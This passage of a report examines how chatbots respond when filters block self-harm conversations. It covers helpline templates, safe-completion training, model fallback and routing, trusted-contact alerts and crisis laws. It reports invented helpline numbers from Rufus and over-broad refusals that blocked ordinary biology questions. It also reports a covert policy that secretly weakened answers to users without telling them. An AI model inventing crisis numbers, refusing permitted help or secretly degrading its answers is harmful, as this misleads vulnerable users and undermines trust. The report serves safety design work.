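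Both trials also studied a different situation from a block in a modern chatbot. Neither involved a large language model, and the Koko trial predates products such as ChatGPT by several years. Koko's users had written to other people, and nobody had withheld an answer from them. A chatbot user whose supportive conversation has just been cut off may be less willing to follow a link.

### Numbers that don't work

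A message can lead to help only if the service it names exists and accepts the person's call. Hart told several chatbots about recent struggles and thoughts of self-harm, and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave accurate details for British services. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave American lines, and some also added a few international numbers or offered to look up local ones.

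Meta AI repeatedly answered the request for a helpline with a generic refusal, "I can't help you with this request at the moment". When Hart removed the mention of self-harm, it gave helpline numbers for Florida. Meta blamed a technical glitch and fixed it. A newly created Replika character ignored the disclosure and replied, "I like my name". The request was an ordinary one, but this was one journalist's test with one main prompt, and several of the companies have since changed their products.

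Specialist apps have similar problems. Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026), in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, had three psychologists score six AI apps on their crisis support between December 2025 and January 2026. Wysa scored highest, with 40.3 out of 65 points, and Replika scored 13. Youper displayed shortened web links that users couldn't tap or copy. One working link led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another triggered a browser security warning. None of the six apps offered its crisis information offline.

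Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, which makes another mental health app, so he has an interest in how its competitors score. But anyone can check whether a link is broken. The article also cites a survey by Dwyer and colleagues of 302 mental health apps, only 15% of which included the 988 line. Fourteen apps, with more than 3.5 million combined downloads, gave hotlines that were wrong or didn't work.

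A language model can also invent a helpline number. Rufus gave Futurism's testers several numbers for the "National Suicide Prevention Lifeline", a name that the American service dropped in 2022. Some had too many digits, and one led to an automated error message when the testers called it.

Timing also matters. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number to a user with suicidal thoughts. Two of those gave it two messages after the user disclosed the thoughts, and neither made it a link, so the user would have had to type it in.

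Giving someone a wrong helpline number can be worse than giving none. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an early version of a study of how language models handle crises, warns that a helpline that is closed or doesn't exist can deepen someone's distress and erode their trust. Golden, a clinician Hart interviewed, said people in acute distress may not have the mental energy to solve the problem and may take the failure as further proof that things are hopeless.

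The company can fix this by keeping its own database of services that lists each one's country, opening hours, languages and contact methods, and by having staff test every entry on a schedule. Ash uses an outside directory called Find a Helpline, which shows whether each service is open. That saves work, but if the directory goes offline, Ash's list does too.

### Three messages for the same block

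Suppose the person using the wellbeing app is an adult in the United States who has typed, "I keep thinking about hurting myself, what do I do?", and the filter has blocked the answer. The app could show any of these messages.

| Message | What appears on the screen | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | "I can't help with that." | The app would show the same words after a question about malware. The person has no sign that anyone considered their safety, and no next step. |
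| Bare hotline | "If you are in crisis, call 988." | The number is right, but the person has to decide whether this counts as a crisis. The message also leaves out texting, which may be the only option for someone who can't talk aloud at home. |
| Fuller template, line 1 | "You may be having thoughts of hurting yourself." | "May" allows for a mistake by the classifier, and the line doesn't assume that the person is suicidal. |
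| Line 2 | "This is an automatic message. The app can't answer what you wrote, but you did nothing wrong by writing it." | The limit belongs to the app, and the person knows that no human being has replied. |
| Line 3 | "If you are badly hurt, or might act on these thoughts soon, call 911." | The most urgent instruction comes before the other options. |
| Line 4 | Three buttons: "Call 988", "Text 988", "Chat with 988" | Golden recommends a small number of local options that people can tap, with a choice of phone, text or chat. |
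| Line 5 | "It's free, day and night. You don't have to be sure it's serious enough." | The belief that their problems weren't serious enough was the reason that Dutch participants chose most often. |
| Line 6 | A button: "Something is putting me off" | As on Koko, this opens short replies to common worries, including fear of the police. Hiding them behind a button keeps the message short. |
| Line 7 | Two buttons: "This isn't about me" and "Back to the chat" | The person can correct the app or carry on. The buttons in line 4 stay on the screen either way. |

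Nobody has tested this exact template, and its length is a weakness because a person in acute distress may read only the first line and the buttons. If a trial showed that people did better with fewer lines, it would be reasonable to cut the second half of line 5 and all of line 6, because the Dutch trial found that tailored replies didn't produce more clicks.

If users worry that a helpline will send the police, the app should tell them what that particular helpline does, and its developers should confirm the wording with the helpline's staff. Koko's figure of less than 1% described American lifelines in 2017, and another country's helpline may have a different policy. The app should not say "We never send the police" about a service that sometimes does, even though this would reassure more people.

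Even the fuller template offers less than a good conversation could. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models in mental health, gives top marks to replies that show compassion, check whether the person is safe, provide local crisis lines, ask about a crisis plan and follow up later. Fixed text can do some of this. Koko, for instance, automatically checked on people some hours after showing them the list. But fixed text can't respond to the details of what someone has written.

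### Wrong categories and repeated messages

A fixed message does the most damage when it doesn't fit the user's problem. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot that they had been raped. The chatbot replied that this "shows me how much you care about connexion" and called it "kind of beautiful".

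Less extreme mismatches are probably common. On Koko, 264 of the 1,580 people whose posts the system classified as a crisis reported that they had written about someone else. A message for a person who is self-harming doesn't help a frightened parent who wants to know what to do. Neutral wording and a "This isn't about me" button reduce the harm, provided the button leads to advice for people supporting someone else.

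A category also reveals little about how serious the danger is. Chatbots tend to agree with experts about very low and very high suicide risk but repeatedly fail to distinguish the levels in between, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review. A single self-harm template therefore has to suit both someone with a passing suicidal thought and someone with a plan, so it needs an emergency number and a way back to the conversation.

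Repetition weakens a message that was adequate the first time, and language models can repeat themselves even when they write their own replies. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) collected responses from five models to 2,046 messages about mental health. GPT-4o mini, one of the older models, often answered disclosures of self-harm or suicidal thoughts with near-identical apologies that it couldn't provide the help the person needed. These apologies typically scored 3 out of 5 for appropriateness. They contained nothing dangerous, but the team thought they might discourage people from seeking help again.

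A user who is blocked again sees the same prewritten message unless the developer has planned for this. The second time, the app could keep the helpline buttons on the screen and shorten the rest to "The numbers above are still there if you want them." It could also offer an "I've already tried this" button, since someone who called a helpline an hour ago needs a different suggestion or a person to talk to.

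### Why fixed text is still useful

The main advantage of a template is that people can review it before anyone in danger sees it. A psychologist, a translator, helpline staff and people who have self-harmed can all read the same 20 messages and debate the wording. They can't review generated text this way because it doesn't exist until the user's message arrives. Woebot's team read its 2,207 replies after users had seen them.

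Templates also make mistakes easier to fix. Soon after Futurism told Amazon about the invented numbers, many of its test questions returned what looked like a prewritten message with the correct 988 line. If a number changes, the company edits the template once and every user gets the new number. Correcting the answers a model generates takes longer, and the old answer may still appear when someone words the question differently.

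Finally, a template can appear even when the main model can't answer. The text takes up almost no space, so the app can store it on the phone along with the numbers to call in the user's country. If the provider's servers are down or the internet connection fails, the person can still read the message and make an ordinary phone call.

But something has to trigger the message. If the classifier runs on the same servers as the model, an outage stops both, and the app can no longer detect that the person has written about self-harm. A "Get help now" button that is always on the screen and opens the stored list would still work.

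## Answers from the model, another model or a person

A model or a person can respond to what a particular user has written, which a template can't do. But a filter may block the model's reply too, and a person may take an hour to arrive.

### Training a model to answer within limits

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this approach could give a malicious user a full answer if they found the right wording, and could leave an honest user without help if their wording seemed suspicious. They gave o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. The first read like an engineering question, and o3 answered it completely. The second had slightly more suspicious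 wording, and o3 refused it in one sentence.

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method based on the safety of the answer instead of the user's motives. In the first stage, OpenAI creates training examples by giving a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for that topic. The model works through the policy before answering, and another model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory.

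In the examples, harmless requests get full answers, and requests on restricted subjects get general guidance without working details. When the model can't safely help with any part of a request, it politely declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Two other models do the scoring. One gives a safety score, s, and the other a helpfulness score, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

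r = h × s

An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no practical instructions. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
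|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with a few practical details | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so a response that scores zero for safety earns zero overall, however helpful it is. If OpenAI averaged them, complete instructions would earn 0.50, almost as much as the flat refusal at 0.55.

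The formula can still favor a more helpful response that slightly breaks the policy. If the safe overview scored only 0.5 for helpfulness, it would earn 0.50 overall, while the version with practical details would earn 0.54. The result depends on how harshly the safety model scores small violations.

### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. Those in the second, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many other ways too, so any difference in their results could have several causes. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times.

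GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. In the controlled pair, the new training improved safety when intent was unclear and left it about the same on other prompts. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the team thinks the extra failures were mostly minor.

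In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2. A model that adds such advice to every refusal gains a point without providing any more of what the user asked for. The scale also left out unsafe answers.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, gave more convincing support. Three to five of them judged the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled comparison, they found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the older model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the older model's.

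The new models' mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

The team reported results for illegal activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not for self-harm. An answer about car theft can be safe because it leaves out dangerous information, but a person who writes "I keep thinking about hurting myself" may not have asked for any, and the quality of the reply depends on what the model says.

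Mental health conversations appear to have needed separate work. OpenAI wrote at the launch that all GPT-5 models had the new training, but it later reported that the August version scored 0.273 out of 1 on a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations. An updated version scored 0.926 in October. On messages in which people expressed an intent to harm themselves, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933. OpenAI warned that these tests were new and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

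Responding safely is harder in speech than in text. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its GPT-Live-1 voice model on prompts it had written to probe weak points and converted to audio. The model scored 0.98 on self-harm, up from 0.72 for the earlier voice system, but 0.84 on mental health, meaning that about one in six mental health prompts got an unsatisfactory answer. Long conversations are also difficult, because the danger may become clear only after many messages. OpenAI reported that a later update improved safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%.

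OpenAI has also written the approach into its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. A September 2025 revision made safe completion the standard style of refusal, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except in categories "that require refusal or safe completion".

### When a filter blocks the safe answer

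This training shapes what the main model writes but has no effect on what users see after an outside classifier blocks the text. A diagram in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter summary of the method, shows content filtering as a separate step from shaping the model's behaviour. A model with this training can therefore write a careful answer about self-harm that the classifier still blocks.

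The developer can request another answer after a block. For example, the app could tell the model to respond kindly, ask whether the person is safe, and avoid any mention of methods. But if an input filter blocked the person's words, sending them again will probably produce another block. The app could instead send a neutral description, such as "The user has written about thoughts of self-harm". This is more likely to pass the filter, but it gives the model little more information than the writer of a template would have.

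A safe completion on the model's first attempt adds no delay and brings nobody new into the conversation. A second attempt makes the user wait for another answer and another check, and it may also fail. A sensible limit is one retry, with a prewritten message ready if the filter blocks that too.

### Retrying on a weaker model

Anthropic's fallback system, introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, sends blocked requests to a different model. Fable 5 was capable enough in cybersecurity and biology to help attackers, so Anthropic had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests that its classifiers blocked in those fields. The company called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

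The second model is safer because it is less capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request about such work could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. The second model can still discuss the chemistry with both, but it gives the poisoner less help than Fable would.

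In Anthropic's own apps, the process on late-2026 models works like this:

1. A classifier flags the request. It checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's memory of earlier chats, so the cause may be something the user never typed.
2. The app runs the same request on another model in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for attack techniques in cybersecurity.
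3. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on the second model until the user changes it back. If the flagged request is still in the history, changing back may cause another switch.

If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to the weaker model. Some requests never reach a second model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning outright. The second model also has its own filters, so it may refuse too. Anthropic runs verification programmes for legitimate security and biology work, which organisations can apply to. These help laboratories with months of work ahead but are too slow for someone who needs an answer the same day.

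Developers who build on Claude have to turn the feature on. They can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each category or choose up to three themselves, which the system tries in order. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, but users can see that the model changed only if the app displays this.

Later messages in the conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids a first attempt that would probably fail again. These replies don't include the handoff marker, because no model has refused that message. An app that checks only for the marker would notify the user of the first switch but label the next answers with the wrong model.

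Anthropic remembers the choice by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the conversation, rather than the messages themselves. The main model, Fable 5, raises a larger privacy concern because Anthropic keeps all its traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to investigate attacks and mistaken blocks. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and logs every time an employee looks at it.

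### What a fallback can't cover

The original refusal stands if Anthropic recommends no second model for the category, or if the second model is overloaded. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity, because otherwise requests that should fall back to the second model are refused at busy times, and whether a user gets an answer could depend on the time of day.

Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch to a fallback model. If Fable is overloaded or returns a server error, the developer gets that error instead of an answer from another model.

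The user has to wait while the first model's attempt fails and the second begins. With streaming, the refusal can come halfway through an answer. The second model then continues from the text already on the screen, so one answer may contain text from both models. Without streaming, the second model starts over and the user never sees what the first one wrote.

Switching also makes the product less predictable. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers' results depended on how they treated refusals. Fable 5 came first on one broad index of ability when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused, but its ranking fell considerably when testers counted refusals as failures. A company working in biology that chooses Fable 5 because of such a ranking may find that a weaker model answers many of its requests.

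At first, this applied to nearly everyone who asked about biology. Anthropic had set the classifier to block almost all such questions, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results, rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. Across all subjects, classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and switches on biology questions fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

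The fallback made it tolerable for the filter to block almost every question about biology, since a patient who asked about a blood test still got an answer from a model that had been among Anthropic's best a few weeks before. Anthropic could hardly have launched with such a broad filter if patients had seen blank screens instead. The fallback also weakens the pressure to fix the filter's mistakes.

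A less capable model would be a poor fallback for the person in the wellbeing app. Self-harm doesn't require advanced scientific ability, so a weaker model would be no safer, and it might be worse at judging what the person needs. Anthropic's named categories also don't include self-harm. An app for people in distress needs a second model that handles such conversations better than the first.

### Sending distressed users to a more careful model

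OpenAI tried sending some ChatGPT conversations to a different model in September 2025. ChatGPT already had a router, a program that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety rules more consistently.

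The router picks a model before any model writes an answer, so nothing is blocked and the user gets a reply instead of a refusal. This avoids the feeling of rejection that people described after refusals, at least as long as they don't notice the change of model.

Users protested in August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o "helped me through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". Sam Altman brought GPT-4o back and promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. By late September, users who had chosen GPT-4o were again getting replies from another model. Many noticed, although The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify them.

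Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded with a public statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", which involve many more users than those in acute distress. ChatGPT switched models for one message at a time and would say which model was active if the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one subscriber's complaint about "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and reported that users couldn't turn the routing off.

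| | Anthropic's fallback, late 2026 | OpenAI's routing, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A classifier blocks a request, usually about cybersecurity, biology or AI development | The system detects a sensitive or emotional topic |
| Who answers | A less capable model | A model that OpenAI considers better at such conversations |
| What the user sees | A notice and a label | The answer, with the model's name only on request |
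| How long it lasts | Until the user switches back | One message |
| Whether users can turn it off | Yes | No |

On 3 October, OpenAI changed the router to send these conversations to an improved GPT-5 Instant, partly because it is faster than GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. OpenAI said Instant now handled them just as well, so people in distress would get help sooner. ChatGPT still named the model only when asked, so the users' complaint about disclosure remained. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the dispute over that model but did not settle whether users should know about a switch.

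Switching models message by message can also unsettle users. In the wellbeing app, the router might send "I keep thinking about hurting myself" to the careful model and "sorry, forget it" to the ordinary one, although the second message may need just as much care. A router should therefore choose a model based on the whole conversation and keep using the careful one for some time after the last sign of danger.

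### Whether to tell the user

OpenAI's users at least received an answer from a model meant to help them. Anthropic briefly went further with Fable 5 by deliberately weakening its answers to requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found the policy in a 319-page safety document within hours of the release. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

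Researchers who often agree with Anthropic on safety joined the protests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for keeping the safeguard hidden: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so the company could aim it at a smaller set of requests and make fewer mistakes. The spokesperson who apologised also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

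A safeguard's mistake harms an honest user far more when they can't see it. Someone who knows their request went to Opus can rephrase it, check the answer more carefully or use another product. Someone who unknowingly receives weakened code may spend a week looking for a fault in their own work, or give up on a good idea because the test failed. Secretly weakening answers also gives everyone else a reason to doubt a bad answer, even if no safeguard changed it. Most users would probably accept a few more visible mistakes to avoid hidden ones.

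The argument for not telling users about a switch is stronger when someone is in distress, because a notice such as "We have moved you to a safer model" could sound like an accusation. A label with the model's name, and an explanation for anyone who taps it, would avoid this. Users can't tell the reason from the name alone, since products also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI, for example, has moved paying users to a smaller model when they reached the limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

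### Alerting someone the user trusts

A model cannot visit a user in danger or sit with them. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name someone it may alert if the user seems to be in danger. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the feature works.

In the settings, the user chooses one adult, such as a friend or relative. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else. Either the user or the chosen person can end the arrangement at any time.

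When the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with them, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. The message doesn't include any of the chat, but it says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in with the user, and links to advice on how to have that conversation.

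The user gives consent before a crisis, when they are more likely to be able to think calmly than if the app asked during acute distress whether it may call a friend. The warning keeps the alert from coming as a surprise and gives the user a chance to speak first.

For teenagers, the contact is a parent, so they have less choice over who finds out. A parent can link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over by email invitation, and OpenAI notifies the parent if it detects that the child is in acute distress. Some teenagers whom Ramirez and colleagues interviewed used chatbots because they feared that a therapist would tell their parents. If they expect ChatGPT to do the same, they may avoid the words that trigger an alert or move to a chatbot that doesn't send any. For other families, an alert may be the first sign that something is wrong. The number of alerts sent doesn't show how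 often either happens.

Both arrangements reduce the user's privacy. OpenAI withholds the chat from the trusted contact, but its reviewers have to examine the situation to decide whether to send an alert. A contact who receives an alert learns something very private about the user, or something false if the flag was a mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. Leaving out the chat protects the user, but it also means the contact can't tell how urgently to respond.

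The chosen contact may also be the wrong person. A partner who seemed supportive when the user set up the feature may be causing the distress six months later. Users can change the contact, but few people in crisis will think to do so. An occasional reminder to review the choice would help.

### When nobody is available

OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour. An alert an hour later may still be very useful for someone who has felt low for weeks, but it comes too late for someone who might act in the next ten minutes. Koko's moderators took only about 77 seconds on average, but they were judging a single post and didn't have to decide whether to alert a friend.

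The hour also covers only the review. The contact still has to see the message, understand it and reach the user. The alert doesn't help if the contact is asleep, on a plane or has changed their number, and users can't name a second person. If the contact doesn't answer the invitation within a week, the feature doesn't become active. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the feature works only on personal accounts, which excludes someone who writes about self-harm on a work account.

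ChatGPT continues to recommend helplines and emergency services alongside the alert. The reviewers decide whether to notify the contact but don't talk to the user, so during the review the user has only the chatbot and whatever help it has shown them.

A smaller company might prefer to have a counsellor join the chat, which would give the user a human reply without involving friends or family, but staffing this would be difficult. If the wellbeing app has 100,000 daily users and its classifier flags 0.2% of them each day, counsellors have 200 conversations to handle. At half an hour each, these take 100 hours a day, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. The app needs more counsellors if most of the flags come late at night. Even if many flags are false positives, the work doesn't shrink much, because a counsellor has to read each conversation to find out.

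At some point all the counsellors will be busy. The worst outcome is for a user to be told that a person is coming and then hear nothing, since they may put off calling a helpline while they wait. The app should give an honest estimate of the wait before the user joins the queue and keep the helpline buttons on the screen the whole time. If no counsellor has joined by the estimated time, the app should tell the user and stop showing that it is connecting. Outside staffed hours, it shouldn't offer a counsellor at all.

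## What mental health bodies and laws ask for

Most published advice on helping people at risk is written for doctors or website moderators. Psychologists and suicide prevention charities have begun to write about AI, and several US states and China now legally require some crisis responses. None of these documents specifies what users should see after a filter blocks an answer, so developers have to infer it from more general instructions.

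### Advice about chatbots

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) gives the most detailed advice directly about AI. It covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as wellness apps. The association calls these tools' ability to manage a crisis "limited and unpredictable" and warns that relying on an app alone in an emergency can be dangerous.

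Two of its recommendations to developers apply to blocks. Developers must build in safeguards that "detect and interrupt harmful conversations", such as those about self-harm or disordered eating. All apps also need rigorously tested crisis procedures that immediately give people clear contact details for human-run services, such as 988, and clickable links.

A silent error meets the first recommendation because it interrupts the conversation, but it fails the second, as does a generic refusal. The association doesn't define "interrupt", which could mean stopping the answer permanently or pausing to show a helpline before the conversation continues. It offers no sample wording for a crisis message, and it lists the proper role of AI in crisis care as an open question for researchers.

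The association also recommends that people regularly review a representative sample of conversations. If the sample included blocked ones, reviewers would see blank responses that don't always appear in a developer's error statistics.

The Jed Foundation is an American charity that works to prevent youth suicide. Its *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* calls the advisory one of the clearest statements yet on AI tools and mental health.

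Samaritans, which runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland, warns in its February 2026 policy briefing *AI Chatbots* that safeguards can weaken during long conversations and that chatbots may miss a crisis when someone hides suicidal thoughts. The charity accepts that chatbots can offer information and supportive messages if developers take care. It also worries about people who become attached to a chatbot that is then suddenly withdrawn. That concern is about losing a whole product, but someone whose conversation stops without explanation may feel a similar, smaller loss.

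The briefing is mainly for the government and doesn't cover how developers should word a message or when they should end a chat. Samaritans wants Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to publish guidance on chatbots under the Online Safety Act, including what it expects on suicide and self-harm. In December 2025, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that, as she understood it, the act did not cover every chatbot.

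### Advice for websites and clinics

Samaritans' older guidance, *Managing self-harm and suicide content online* (2020), is much more specific, but it is for sites where users post their own material, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Samaritans says a site that removes a post should tell the user why, how to post again safely and where to find support. Messages to people in distress, including automated messages, should be understanding and make no assumptions about the user. They should also be short, because distress makes it hard to take in much information, and should list services open 24 hours a day.

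"I can't help with that" is certainly short, but it does none of the rest.

Samaritans considers closing or pausing an account a last resort, because the site may be someone's only source of support. A site that does so should give a reason, point the user to help and explain how to appeal. OpenAI's irreversible "identifier blocked" error falls well short of these standards.

The charity recommends some filters, such as blocking searches for suicide methods. But sites remove posts partly to protect other readers, and a private chat has none. A user whose message to a chatbot is blocked therefore has at least as strong a claim to an explanation as someone whose post is removed.

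Clinical guidance applies less directly to a blocked user. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, published *Self-harm* (2022) for health and social care staff shortly before ChatGPT came out. The guideline covers intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever the purpose. NICE expects staff to consider each person's needs, preferences and values as well as the guideline.

The guideline is stricter about continuing contact than anything written for chatbots. A GP who assesses someone after an episode of self-harm must provide the first aftercare within 48 hours, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm* (2022), a summary of the guideline. The nearest equivalent in an app would be a message the next day asking how the person is.

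*Assessment and management of self-harm and suicide risk in young people* (Mughal, Ougrin and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to speak to young people with respect, compassion and sympathy, to assess each person's needs individually, and not to base treatment solely on risk scores. A classifier's output is a kind of risk score, though it rates a text rather than a person. By this standard, using it to show a helpline seems reasonable, because a mistake does little harm, but using it alone to end a conversation is harder to defend.

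### What New York, California and Hawaii require

Three states had laws on AI companions in force by December 2026. Nine more will follow in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws apply to the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

The table is based on California's *Companion chatbots* (2025, better known as SB 243), New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, and Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), which took effect on 14 July 2026.

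| State | Detecting suicidal thoughts | Showing crisis resources | Publishing the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The companion must have a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm | A notification that refers the user to services such as 988 or a crisis text line | No duty in this section |
| California | The operator must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and must respond whenever a user expresses them or mentions self-harm | A notification that refers the user to crisis services, including a suicide hotline or text line | Details on the operator's website, and yearly reports to the state from July 2027 |
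| Hawaii | The operator must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and the risk of self-harm | Reasonable efforts to give a response that refers the user to crisis services | No website duty, but yearly reports to the health department from January 2028 |

Hawaii's and California's laws both contain the phrase "evidence-based methods", although Tobey and colleagues describe Hawaii's as the only reference to clinical practice in these laws apart from Oregon's. Neither state defines the phrase. An operator could argue that a classifier tested on labelled messages qualifies, while a psychologist might expect a method tested against clinical assessments.

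None of the three laws sets an accuracy target or a threshold. They also don't require operators to check that a helpline number works, although some mental health apps have listed numbers that don't work. The American Psychological Association asks for "validated resources", which is a better standard.

California's reports will include the number of crisis referrals each operator showed in the previous year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Few such figures exist, so these would be useful, but changes in them could be hard to interpret. If an operator's count doubles in a year, it may have more users in distress or it may have lowered its threshold for showing referrals. The law doesn't require operators to report how many referrals were mistakes, how many answers a filter blocked or whether anyone contacted a service.

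### When a block meets these laws

In all three states, a blank screen is probably hardest to defend when the classifier has worked correctly. A company that misses a suicidal message can at least argue that it made reasonable efforts. If its filter flags the message as self-harm and the app then shows nothing, the company has detected the danger but failed to provide a referral.

The legal position is less clear if another company's filter blocked the message. If the wellbeing app runs in New York and its provider blocks "I keep thinking about hurting myself" without naming a category, the app's developer may not know that the message concerned self-harm. But New York requires the companion to have a protocol for detecting such messages, so relying on a filter that never reports self-harm would be a weak defence. Hawaii's law creates no liability for a model's developer when another company's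 companion breaks the rules.

California's law requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The yearly report must also describe measures to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that wording covers even a sympathetic reply that asks whether the person is safe. A cautious company could decide it is safest to block every answer on the subject and show only a hotline.

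The legislature probably didn't intend this, since the law also requires the operator to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. Hawaii's version of the reporting duty avoids the ambiguity by referring to responses "promoting" suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Companies in California can reasonably read their law the same way, but they could be more confident if the legislature changed the word.

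California and Hawaii also enforce their laws differently. In California, someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Hawaii treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice and does not let individuals sue under its law.

Many chatbots fall outside these rules. California exempts bots used only for customer service, which would probably include Amazon's Rufus. Hawaii's law covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An app could avoid the law by never asking users how they feel unless they bring it up, but it would then have to give up checking on them unprompted the next day, which is the closest an app can come to aftercare.

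### China's rule on contacting a guardian

China considered a much stronger requirement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft rules required developers to prepare template responses that comfort distressed users and encourage them to seek professional help. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation.

Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar, objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The requirement would also have been very hard to staff.

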